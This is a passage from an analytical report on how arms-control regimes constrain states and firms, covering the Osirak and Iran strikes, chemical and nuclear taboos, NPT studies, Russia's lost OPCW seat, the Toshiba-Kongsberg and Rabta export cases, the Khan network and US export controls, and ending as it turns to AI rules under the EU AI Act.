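Supporters of the raid point out that France never rebuilt the reactor and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. "Revisiting Osirak", a 2011 article by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources to challenge this view. She found that before the attack Iraq had kept open the option of building a weapon but had no organised programme to do so. Saddam Hussein started one afterwards, in secret, and chose to enrich uranium because Iraq could no longer rely on a foreign reactor. Enrichment was slower and harder,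 and the work was badly managed, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

Both sides can accept that the raid closed off one route to a bomb and made Saddam more determined to find another. They disagree mainly about what he would have done if Israel had not attacked. The raid probably delayed a weapons programme if he would have started one anyway, but it probably made matters worse if he would have stayed undecided, with French technicians and IAEA inspectors visiting the reactor. Israel gained several years either way, but the programme ended only with the 1991 war and the inspections that followed.

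"Attacking the Atom" (2011), by Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, examines attacks from the Second World War onwards, including those on German, Iraqi and Syrian facilities. It finds that strikes delayed some programmes, but that earlier successes are a poor guide to how well attacks would work against well-protected, dispersed sites. Their related 2010 study found that governments were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, the nuclear sites of states they had recently fought, highly autocratic states, and states whose foreign policies differed sharply from their own. As with sanctions, this makes the effect of strikes hard to judge. Attackers choose the programmes they fear most, so a programme that grows after a strike might have grown without one.

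In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics looks for that kind of backlash across all countries seeking nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012. Petrovics measures a programme by its enrichment and reprocessing plants and checks whether it grew or shrank in the year after each kind of pressure. Programmes grew in 23 per cent of the cases that followed explicit military threats and 14 per cent of those that did not. For sanctions, the figures were 16 and 14 per cent. Countries with nuclear cooperation agreements scaled back in 12 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for countries without them.

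Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works better than coercion, but these simple percentages support that only weakly. Only 26 cases involved an explicit military threat. Programmes grew in six of them (23 per cent), compared with about four expected at the usual rate. Governments also tend to threaten determined states and sign agreements with cooperative ones. The paper uses a fuller statistical model to try to account for other policies, but no model can easily measure how badly a government wants a bomb.

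Petrovics also states that Iraq and Syria both stepped up their weapons programmes in response to attacks. That is well supported for Iraq but doubtful for Syria. After Israel destroyed a secret reactor there in 2007, Syria cleared the site, and no one has shown that it rebuilt the programme elsewhere. Syria had relied on North Korean help and had only one known reactor, so it had much less to rebuild with than a country that could make its own equipment.

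### How far the strikes set Iran back

Iran is a much harder target than Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007, partly because most of its nuclear knowledge would survive even if bombs destroyed its plants. By June 2025 it had been enriching uranium for years, had trained its own specialists and built its own centrifuges, and held a large stockpile of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

Official estimates of the damage differed from the start. President Trump said the June 2025 strikes had obliterated the main sites. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated, in a preliminary assessment that leaked within days, that they had delayed the programme by a few months. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman put the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, thought Iran could be running some centrifuges again within months.

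These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Iran might need years to replace its large plants but only months to set up a small one, and a small plant might be enough to turn uranium already enriched to 60 per cent into weapons material. The delay therefore depends heavily on whether Iran can still reach its stockpile and whether it has spare centrifuges, and inspectors have lost track of both.

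By November 2026, 17 months had passed since the first strikes, much longer than the delay in the leaked estimate and most of the delay in the Pentagon's. The United States and Israel had attacked again in February 2026, which suggests that they did not expect the first campaign to hold Iran back for long. The second campaign may have extended the delay, but without inspectors nobody outside Iran can measure it with much confidence. The 2015 deal limited Iran's enrichment for about three and a half years under inspection. Its limits were also temporary, and it left Iran with thousands of working centrifuges, but other governments knew how many there were.

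## Do norms and reputation restrain states without a formal penalty?

Sanctions and air strikes need a government willing to carry them out. Disapproval requires much less of a government, and nobody can veto it. It can restrain a state in several ways that are easy to confuse.

A norm is a shared view that an act is wrong. A government that accepts the norm may reject the act even if nobody would find out. Reputation is what others expect a state to do next, based on what it has done before. A record of cheating can make other governments wary even if they have no moral objection to what the state did. Status is a state's standing among other states, including the offices they elect it to. A state can lose status because others dislike its foreign policy, even if they still trust it to keep a particular promise.

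### Taboos on using chemical and nuclear weapons

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price uses diplomatic records and public debate to explain why governments treat poison gas as worse than high explosives, which can kill just as cruelly. At The Hague in 1899, governments renounced shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas, before any army had a usable one. Price argues that this set gas apart from other weapons, so anyone who used it later had to justify the choice. Armies broke the ban in the First World War, but governments renewed it in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

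Much of the argument depends on the Second World War, when the main European armies held large stocks of gas and did not use them in battle. Fear of retaliation could also explain this. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not reply in kind. Price thinks the norm protected only countries that regarded each other as civilised, but a simpler explanation is that armies used gas where it was safe.

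The American war against Japan is better evidence for the norm. By 1945 Japan could barely have retaliated against the United States, and gas might have saved American lives on fortified islands. President Franklin Roosevelt had ruled out using it first, and American forces never did. But General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, raised the idea of using gas weeks after Roosevelt died, so the restraint may have depended heavily on Roosevelt himself.

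Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) uses American government records, memoirs and interviews to compare decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. In Korea and Vietnam, the United States lost tens of thousands of soldiers to enemies without nuclear weapons and still did not use its own. Some of the best evidence for the taboo comes from Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who disliked it. In 1953 he told colleagues in private that it would somehow have to be destroyed, and he had no reason to invent an obstacle to his own policy.

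There were practical reasons for restraint as well. The Soviet Union or China might have widened either war, and commanders saw few suitable targets. T. V. Paul prefers to call non-use a tradition, because leaders also worried about their country's image and about setting a precedent. Surveys suggest that the public's aversion to nuclear use is far from absolute. In experiments published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about destroying a terrorist weapons laboratory. About half preferred a nuclear strike when it was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one. Survey answers are weak evidence of what a president would do, but the result makes it hard to believe that most people consider nuclear use unthinkable.

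Both books are about using weapons, whereas the dual-use regimes mostly try to stop states from acquiring them. The United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons for most of the period Tannenwald studied, so a strong norm against use can exist alongside a weak one against possession.

Governments accused of breaking a norm usually deny it. Syria and Russia denied using chemical weapons rather than defending their use, which suggests they knew that others found it unacceptable. But a government that feared only sanctions would deny it too. Open use is stronger evidence that a norm does little to restrain the user. Wan, Tefera and colleagues argue in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions did real damage to users' reputations, but they do not measure that damage. They also note that Russia and Ukraine, neither of which joined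 the treaty, have used the weapons openly. The United States, which also never joined, supplied them to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the treaty in 2025.

### States that gave up a nuclear option

*Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), by Maria Rost Rublee, uses interviews and archives in Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany to examine decisions about acquiring nuclear weapons. Drawing on social psychology, Rublee distinguishes governments that became convinced they should not have a bomb from governments that still saw its appeal but wanted others' approval. Some also followed the example of countries they wanted to resemble. The motive affects how long restraint lasts, since a government that only wants approval may reconsider if other states start building bombs.

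Sweden is probably her most useful case. It worked seriously on a nuclear weapon in the 1950s and 1960s and had no formal ally to protect it. A public campaign and a split in the governing party turned opinion against the bomb, and Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. However, its planners also expected Western help in a war with the Soviet Union, and many officers did not want to pay for a bomb out of the budget for aircraft and ships.

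American protection is a much simpler explanation for why Japan and West Germany did not build nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, argue that a state builds a bomb only if it faces a serious threat that no reliable ally covers, and if it can complete the years of development without an attack stopping it. Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) stresses domestic interests instead, arguing that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear weapons because a weapons programme would put both at risk.

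Egypt shows how a government can use a norm without necessarily believing in it. President Gamal Abdel Nasser could not match Israel's nuclear programme, so he used the NPT to stigmatise it. This could work only if other governments took the norm seriously. Egypt did not ratify the treaty until 1981, after making peace with Israel and while seeking foreign power reactors.

All five countries Rublee studied ended up without nuclear weapons. Her interviews can show that officials cared about norms, but she would need cases such as India or Pakistan to show how often the same norms failed.

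### Does NPT membership change what states do?

Statistical studies can include the failures, but they have to account for the fact that states already willing to comply are the ones that tend to join. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want a bomb. The 80 that don't want one all join the treaty, along with five of the 20, and joining changes no state's plans. About 6 per cent of members would then be seeking a bomb, compared with all 15 outsiders, so the treaty would look extremely effective despite having achieved nothing.

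CSIS's review *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 studies linked the NPT to less proliferation. The other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, and they did so in secret, so the results can change if a researcher dates one or two programmes differently.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to deal with the problem in "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year from its observable characteristics, then paired members with non-members that looked similar in that year. The estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in any year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

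The pairs may still differ in how much their leaders privately wanted a bomb, which governments have good reason to hide. According to CSIS, the study's tests showed that these hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. This is decent evidence that membership matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of norms, because members also accept inspections and risk sanctions if they cheat.

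Supporters of the treaty also point out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards, an argument made in CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* This is true, but a state can do much to prepare before it leaves. North Korea separated some plutonium while it was a member and tested its first bomb after announcing its withdrawal.

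Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* argues that states hesitate to renounce nuclear weapons unless they believe others will keep the same promise, so they join when the regime appears to be working. He illustrates this with Australia and Switzerland, which both hesitated over ratification, and tests it on membership data. If he is right, stricter rules can attract members, though Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect demanding rules to deter states from joining. Kaplow (2014) had earlier proposed that news about other members' compliance also affects whether a state keeps its own promise. If so, one unpunished breach could weaken restraint among states that had no part in it.

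A treaty could be useful even if it changed no state's plans, because membership helps show which states support its aims. Kaplow (2015) combines membership of several non-proliferation agreements into a score for how strongly a state supports their aims. A government that has accepted many of them probably has less to hide, so others can look more closely at those that have accepted few. The book's chapter *Enforcement* finds that violators are less likely to face costly penalties the more of these agreements they belong to.

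South Korea had just accepted the Additional Protocol, which, along with its American alliance, could help to explain the IAEA's leniency towards it. If signing agreements earns leniency, a state that plans to cheat over the long term also has a reason to sign them all. Iraq, for example, was an NPT member in good standing until 1991.

### When a bad reputation costs little

Guzman's theory relies on states wanting to protect their reputation for keeping promises. The legal scholar Rachel Brewster, in "Unpacking the State's Reputation" (2009), objects that governments make a state's decisions, and governments change. A leader who breaks an agreement benefits immediately, while the harm to the state's reputation may fall on a successor. Other states may also blame the leader more than the country, and trust the country again after an election or a revolution. A state may also have different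 reputations in different areas, since other governments can notice if it breaks environmental agreements but keeps military ones.

A rough calculation shows how much these objections matter. The reputational loss from being caught can be written as

s × (r₁ − r₂) × V

where V is the value of future deals that depend on trust, r₁ and r₂ are the chances others give the state of keeping its word before and after the breach, and s is the share of the loss that the present government expects to bear. Suppose that V is 40, trust falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the government expects to bear the whole loss. It loses 20, which is more than the 16 needed to deter the state with a patron in the earlier example. If the government expects to bear only half the loss, the figure drops to 10 and it cheats. The result is the same if only half the deals are on issues where the breach affects trust.

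A state that expects distrust whatever it does has even less to lose. If trust falls only from 0.2 to 0.1, the loss is 4. The state might still comply if it believed good conduct would improve its reputation. Iran had reason to doubt this after 2018, when it lost American sanctions relief despite keeping to the main limits of the nuclear deal.

The historical cases support Brewster only in part. OPCW members restored Syria's rights 19 months after Bashar al-Assad fell, partly because they saw the new government as different. But when Joe Biden's administration tried to revive the Iran deal, which its predecessor had abandoned, Iran wanted guarantees that a later president would not leave again. Syria's old political system had collapsed, while the American system was still in place and Iran could see that it might produce another withdrawal.

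A state's reputation on one issue seems to stay partly separate from its reputation on others. The United States already believed that the Soviet Union was breaking the biological convention when the two signed a treaty in July 1991 to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty provided for detailed inspections, so the United States did not have to rely much on Soviet honesty. Distrust can therefore increase the verification that an agreement needs without preventing the agreement.

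### Russia's lost seat at the OPCW

Votes for the OPCW's Executive Council are an unusually clear measure of a state's status. Russia lost its seat in November 2023, leaving it off the council for the first time in the organisation's history, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). It has failed to regain a seat in every election since.

| Year | Eastern European seats | Elected, with votes where known | Votes for Russia |
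|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | 65 |
| 2024 | 2 | Czech Republic 128, North Macedonia 86 | 56 |
| 2025 | 3 | Slovenia 122, Slovakia 107, Ukraine 99 | 51 |
| 2026 | 2 | Poland 117, Estonia 111 | 46 |

The OPCW's records confirm who stood and who won in the first three elections, but they give no vote totals (*Report of the Twenty-Eighth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, 2023; *Chairperson's Report of the Proceedings of the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference*, 2024; OPCW report for 2025). Russia's totals come from its state news agency, TASS, which had no obvious reason to make the defeats look worse. The 2024 total is from its article *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council*. Ukraine's 99 votes in 2025 come from its foreign minister, quoted in Krychkovska's *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical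 Weapons* (2025).

In 2023 Russia was one vote short of the required minimum of 66, but it came last of four candidates for three seats, so one more vote would not necessarily have given it a seat. Its total later fell from 56 in 2024 to 46 in 2026. Those two years are the easiest to compare because two seats were available each time.

Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, blamed a voting formula that he said unfairly forced Russia and its supporters to vote for their direct rivals, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*. The African Group also circulated a paper calling the voting irregular, after which OPCW members agreed in 2024 to discuss the election rules.

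The formula does not seem to explain Russia's defeats. If each ballot had to name two countries, and only three stood in 2026, as in 2024, the vote totals imply 135 ballots in 2024 and 137 in 2026. About 41 per cent of ballots would have named Russia in 2024, and 34 per cent in 2026. In 2026, 91 ballots would have named both its rivals, almost twice as many as named Russia.

The reason for members' objections is less clear. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said in November 2023 that Russia had lost three elections to international bodies in less than a month (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia fails to be elected to executive council of chemical weapons watchdog*, 2023). That suggests a general reaction to the invasion of Ukraine more than a judgement about chemical weapons. Russia alleged Western threats and financial blackmail, according to China Daily. Such pressure is possible, but the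 ballot was secret, so a government that publicly gave in to threats could still have voted for Russia.

Regional politics also mattered. Russia had to compete for a Council seat with neighbours that opposed its war. Iran faced no contested vote in the Asian group in 2025, so it won a seat by acclamation, and the United States could only dissociate itself from the decision.

Russia clearly wants the seat. TASS's *Russia calls on OPCW member states to support its candidacy* reported that it was still asking other members for support on the day of the 2026 vote. In 2024 Tarabrin argued that Russia had almost 37 per cent of the declared sites in Eastern Europe subject to OPCW inspection. The practical loss is modest, though, because Russia would have only one vote out of 41, and it remains a full member of the convention with a vote in the Conference.

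There is no sign that losing the seat changed Russia's conduct. The OPCW has reported tear gas at the Ukrainian front three times, all after Russia first lost the vote, though none of the reports named the user. In November 2026 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, was still accusing Russia of using banned chemicals as weapons, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*. No independent count compares Russian use before and after the votes. Nothing suggests that Russia would have used more gas if it had kept its seat, though this is possible.

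The lost seat also gives Russia little reason to change, because nobody has told it how to win the seat back. Syria's suspension, by contrast, came with a list of things Syria had to do. Members vote in secret and give no reasons, and many may keep voting against Russia for as long as the war lasts, whether or not Russia uses tear gas.

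## How are firms made to comply?

The weapons treaties bind states, so a company that sells bomb-making equipment abroad can break only national law. Its own government can require a licence for each export and prosecute a firm that lies to get one. Foreign governments have to act less directly, by refusing to buy from the firm, banning its products from their market, or stopping the sale of parts to it. They can also threaten it with secondary sanctions, as the United States did to keep European companies out of Iran after 2018. How well these measures work depends on how much the firm needs the other country's customers or suppliers.

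### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed on which goods to keep from communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris. It began work in 1950 and eventually included Japan and every NATO member except Iceland. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, explains that CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no penalties for members that ignored its lists. Its decisions had to be unanimous, and each government enforced them through its own customs and police.

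This system could penalise firms for being honest. In 1976 an American company applied to sell metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, and the US government asked CoCom for an exception because similar French presses were available. French exporters had sold such presses without asking CoCom. France never admitted this, so CoCom refused the exception and the American company lost the sale.

Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, turned down a Soviet request for advanced milling machines in the mid-1970s, and a French rival apparently filled the order instead. When Soviet officials hinted at another order in 1979 and 1980, the company's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business", according to Time's report on an inquiry commissioned by Toshiba.

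The Soviet navy wanted quieter submarine propellers because John Walker, an American spying for the Soviets, had revealed how well the US Navy could track their submarines by noise. Propellers make less noise when their blades are cut more precisely. CoCom banned sales to the Soviet bloc of milling machines that could cut along more than two axes at once. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, provided the computers to control them.

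Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a two-axis model to help an electricity utility in Leningrad, but the machines went to a shipyard. Kongsberg gave the Norwegian authorities a matching story about its computers. When Soviet officials visited the Japanese factory, engineers demonstrated only the simple functions during working hours and showed them the rest once the plant was empty. A second sale, of four five-axis machines disguised as drilling equipment, followed in 1983.

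Kazuo Kumagai, an employee of the small trading company that had brought the two sides together, eventually reported the sale to CoCom. Japanese officials said he had first demanded money to keep quiet. According to a Christian Science Monitor headline, Kumagai said he wanted to protect the security of Japan and the free world. Pentagon officials said they had discovered the sale from other clues.

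Detection achieved nothing at first. When MITI questioned Toshiba Machine's executives, they all told the same false story, while employees burned documents in the factory's furnaces. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA officer who worked on the case, records that Japan rejected American evidence in 1986. Fred Iklé, who had asked in 1961 what would happen after detection, raised the case again for the United States that December, but Japan relied on information from Toshiba to dismiss his approach. Japanese police did not raid the company until April 1987, after the American press had reported the case.

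### Punishing the companies

In May 1987 MITI barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. King's College London puts the lost business at more than $100 million. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary. The presidents of both Toshiba and Toshiba Machine resigned.

The criminal penalties were much lighter. Japan's three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired, so prosecutors could charge the company only for sending spare parts and software in mid-1984. On 22 March 1988 the court fined it 2 million yen, then about $15,700, and gave two managers suspended prison sentences of ten months and a year. The judgment, Tokyo District Court's *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), values the four nine-axis machines at about 4.1 billion yen, about 2,000 times the fine. Norway had charged only one of the eight people under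 investigation when a two-year time limit expired in June 1987.

Both governments tightened their laws. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, extended the time limit for prosecution to match and allowed trading bans of up to three years. According to the National Academies, it also let MITI restrict exports for international security reasons, when previously it could do so only for economic ones. The Norwegian government proposed a ten-year time limit for prosecution and controls on services and technology as well as goods. Both countries needed more staff and promised to add them, as Norway had six officials overseeing its export licences.

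In 1987 the Senate voted to ban the whole Toshiba group from the American market, which was worth $2.5 billion a year to the company. Los Angeles Times' *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba* describes how American companies that relied on Toshiba's parts, including Hewlett-Packard and Compaq, lobbied against the ban. The law passed in August 1988 banned imports for three years, but only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company. It also barred the parent companies from most American government contracts for the same period, as U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix* records. The expected cost to Toshiba had fallen to about $200 million a year.

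The Reagan administration had opposed mandatory sanctions, arguing that they would make allied governments less willing to improve their own controls (Office of Management and Budget, *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions*, 1987). Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, adds that heavier penalties for selling a listed product would make allies less willing to list it. This is a serious problem in a committee where every member has a veto, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom identified the same problem in treaties.

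But Japan had denied the sale until the publicity and anger in Washington became hard to ignore, and it passed its new law while Congress was still debating sanctions. As in Miller's nuclear cases, the threat of sanctions seems to have achieved more than the sanctions that followed. Japan's trade minister called the additional American sanctions "deplorable" because his country had already punished the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*.

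Toshiba Machine was not the only firm to make such sales. In October 1987 the Norwegian police reported that, over ten years, French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls. Of the governments that Norway asked for help, only West Germany's had cooperated, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The police also found that officials at Norway's own trade ministry had destroyed important documents. Each government had an interest in its exporters' sales, and CoCom had no inspectors to find violations that governments overlooked.

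### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of work on propellers and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to catch up. Other estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which is too wide a range for anyone to have measured it precisely.

The timing is a problem for the higher figures. The first two machines were not in place until December 1983, so they can't explain any improvement before then. Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that American officials contradicted each other about whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. Toshiba said that its workers had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*). If so, Toshiba's machines made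 less difference, though the company had an obvious reason to say so.

The Tokyo court found no proof that the sale had harmed international peace and security. The CIA officer, who did not doubt that the sale took place, recalls that many in the Defense Department used the evidence to argue for more spending on submarines. The machines probably helped the Soviet navy, but public evidence does not support the claim that they transformed it.

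### German suppliers at Rabta

In the 1980s Libya built what it called a medicine factory at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli. Its main foreign supplier was Imhausen-Chemie, a West German company that disguised the work as a project in Hong Kong. The United States concluded that the plant would make chemical weapons and raised the matter with Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government, which at first replied that it had no evidence against the company. In February 1989, after weeks of press reports, the government admitted to parliament that its intelligence service had been passing on warnings for years.

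A West German court sentenced the head of Imhausen-Chemie to five years in prison in 1990 for illegal exports and tax evasion. The sentence was much harsher than anything in the Toshiba case, but it came after the plant at Rabta, Libya, was built. When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas and listed Rabta as a former production site.

Ordinary pumps, pipes and valves can go into a chemical weapons plant, and no control list can name them all. Germany therefore began to require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knew they were for a weapons project. The European Union later adopted a similar rule, known as a catch-all control. Such a rule covers far more goods than a list, but prosecutors have to prove what the exporter knew. Germany also made it a crime for its citizens to help build chemical weapons anywhere in the world.

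In 1991, the United States added its own penalty. The U.S. Code required the president to ban imports and government purchases from foreign firms that knowingly helped certain states acquire chemical or biological weapons. The president could first give the firm's government 90 days to act, with a possible extension, and drop the sanctions if that government took "specific and effective actions". This provision largely met Japan's complaint about double punishment and gave governments a reason to prosecute their own exporters quickly.

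### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

A. Q. Khan's network was harder to stop because no single government could see much of it. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He bought parts through a group of European engineers and traders, and he later used many of the same people to sell the technology to other countries.

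A Malaysian company made centrifuge parts for Libya's order under the supervision of a Swiss engineer. Workshops in Turkey supplied electrical equipment, a South African firm built the system for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges, and a trading company in Dubai arranged payments and shipping. Much of this looked like ordinary engineering work. The Malaysian company said it had believed its parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police accepted this.

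Few of those involved received heavy sentences. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, four months after Western governments seized a shipment of the Malaysian parts, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Malaysia detained the Dubai trader, B. S. A. Tahir, for about four years without trial. A Swiss court gave two engineers prison terms no longer than the time they had already spent in custody. Both had helped the CIA, and the Swiss government had destroyed many of the case files, which included bomb designs.

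The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It requires every state to control exports, outlaw private dealing in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and regulate the brokers, shippers and financiers who make such deals possible. Some governments objected that the Council's 15 members were writing law for everyone else. A negotiated treaty, the usual alternative, would have taken years and would not have bound states that didn't join.

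States have carried out the resolution unevenly. By 2022, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one report to the committee that oversees it. Some of the countries Khan's network had used passed export-control laws: Pakistan in 2004, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. The resolution legally required them to, though American pressure probably mattered as well.

The existence of export control laws is weak evidence that a state enforces them. In the Peddling Peril Index, a ranking of national export controls by the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, the average country has scored less than half the available points. Many governments have few customs officers who could recognise a centrifuge part, and some have almost no relevant industry and more urgent problems. The managerial theory fits these cases well, and the 1540 committee matches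 donors with states that ask for help. But the committee can't inspect a country or penalise one that tolerates a profitable smuggling trade.

### Firms that no one can check

An export licence often depends on the buyer's own account of what it will do with the goods. American officials sometimes visit the buyer in an end-use check, but they need the host government's permission. If they can't confirm that a company is genuine, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security may put it on the Unverified List. American suppliers then can't use licence exemptions to ship to the company, and they must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that don't need a licence.

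Even this fairly mild measure can hurt a firm. When the bureau listed two units of WuXi Biologics, a Chinese drug manufacturer, in February 2022, the company's shares fell by more than a fifth in a day. Other firms remain on the list for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 744* (2025) still included three Armenian entries from October 2020.

Until 2022, a company faced few further consequences if the host government blocked a check. In October 2022, the bureau announced a policy with two deadlines. If the government prevents a check for 60 days, the bureau starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, the bureau starts the process of moving it to the Entity List. Companies on that list need a licence for controlled goods and are usually refused one.

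The bureau added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. China's commerce ministry then allowed more checks, and in December the bureau removed 25 Chinese companies, including the remaining WuXi unit. It removed another 27 in August 2023. Russia continued to prevent checks, and the bureau moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List.

The policy seems to have worked where the host government still had valuable trade to protect. Russia had little to gain by admitting American officials because it was already under sweeping export controls over its invasion of Ukraine. The policy also penalises companies for a government decision that an honest firm may be unable to change. The companies that passed were probably those with the least to hide, and a visit can't show where the goods will go after the inspectors leave.

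### Subsidiaries and trade bargains

A company on the Entity List can try to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The bureau tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which it published on 30 September 2025. The rule automatically extends the restrictions to any company that is at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Stakes are added together, so the rule covers a company if two listed companies own 30 and 20 per cent of it (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*). Only ownership counts, so a listed company that held 49 per cent of the shares and controlled the board would not trigger the rule.

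The rule is not in force. The United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, without repealing or changing the rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). For now, suppliers can sell to an unlisted subsidiary unless they know the goods are going to its listed parent.

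China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports in return for the original suspension of the Affiliates Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. A government that controls a supply other countries need can therefore win relief for its companies without any of them changing their conduct.

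The Chinese telecoms company ZTE had benefited from similar bargaining. It pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegal sales to Iran, then lied to American officials about disciplining the staff responsible. In April 2018 the United States cut it off from American parts, and within weeks it stopped its main operations. No fine on Toshiba Machine had come close to that. But President Trump announced in May that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business. The ban ended in July, after the company had paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accepted American-chosen compliance monitors. ZTE complied because it could not replace the parts, while the length of its punishment depended partly on diplomacy. (A later section covers similar controls on AI chips.)

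### Why the chemical industry helped to write its own rules

Chemical companies, by contrast, helped the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the 1980s, trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan sent experts to advise them in Geneva. In September 1989, officials from more than 60 countries met industry representatives in Canberra, where the companies declared their support for a ban. Firms also opened their plants for trial inspections, so negotiators could see what inspectors would need to examine and what a business would want to keep secret.

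Companies could accept the resulting rules. Routine inspections can last up to 96 hours at plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals and up to 24 hours at Schedule 3 plants, unless the inspected state agrees to more. Inspectors can visit a site no more than twice a year under either procedure. A separate annex requires the OPCW to protect confidential business information.

The industry had several reasons to help. Few companies still had any business in chemical weapons, so the industry had little to lose from a ban. Rabta and the sale of ingredients to Iraq had embarrassed it, only a few years after a gas leak at an American-owned plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Companies also expected governments to regulate them anyway, and preferred to explain early which rules would expose their secrets or stop production. Later, the American industry wanted to avoid the convention's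 restrictions on trade with non-members.

American drug companies opposed routine visits under the 2001 draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. A microbe strain can be among a drug company's most valuable secrets, and an inspector could carry away enough of it on a swab to grow more. The companies also would have faced no export restrictions if the protocol failed.

The chemical industry's support made inspections easier to negotiate and carry out, but it came with limits on what inspectors can do. American law, for example, forbids them to take samples out of the country for analysis. The companies that volunteered for trial inspections were not the ones most likely to break the rules. Imhausen-Chemie was building Rabta while the industry's experts were advising the negotiators, and it took foreign intelligence, press reports and a criminal court to deal with the company.

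## What happens today to AI developers and states that refuse AI rules?

No international body can inspect companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) or penalise states that reject AI rules. Governments rely on their own laws to control companies and on trade restrictions to pressure rivals. A company that withholds information from the European Union risks a large fine, but states have so far risked almost nothing by refusing to sign declarations on AI.

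### Declining to sign the European code

Since August 2025, the EU's 2024 AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, such as the models behind chatbots and AI agents, to document new models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models, defined as those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, must also reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. Only five to 15 companies have built models above the threshold, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

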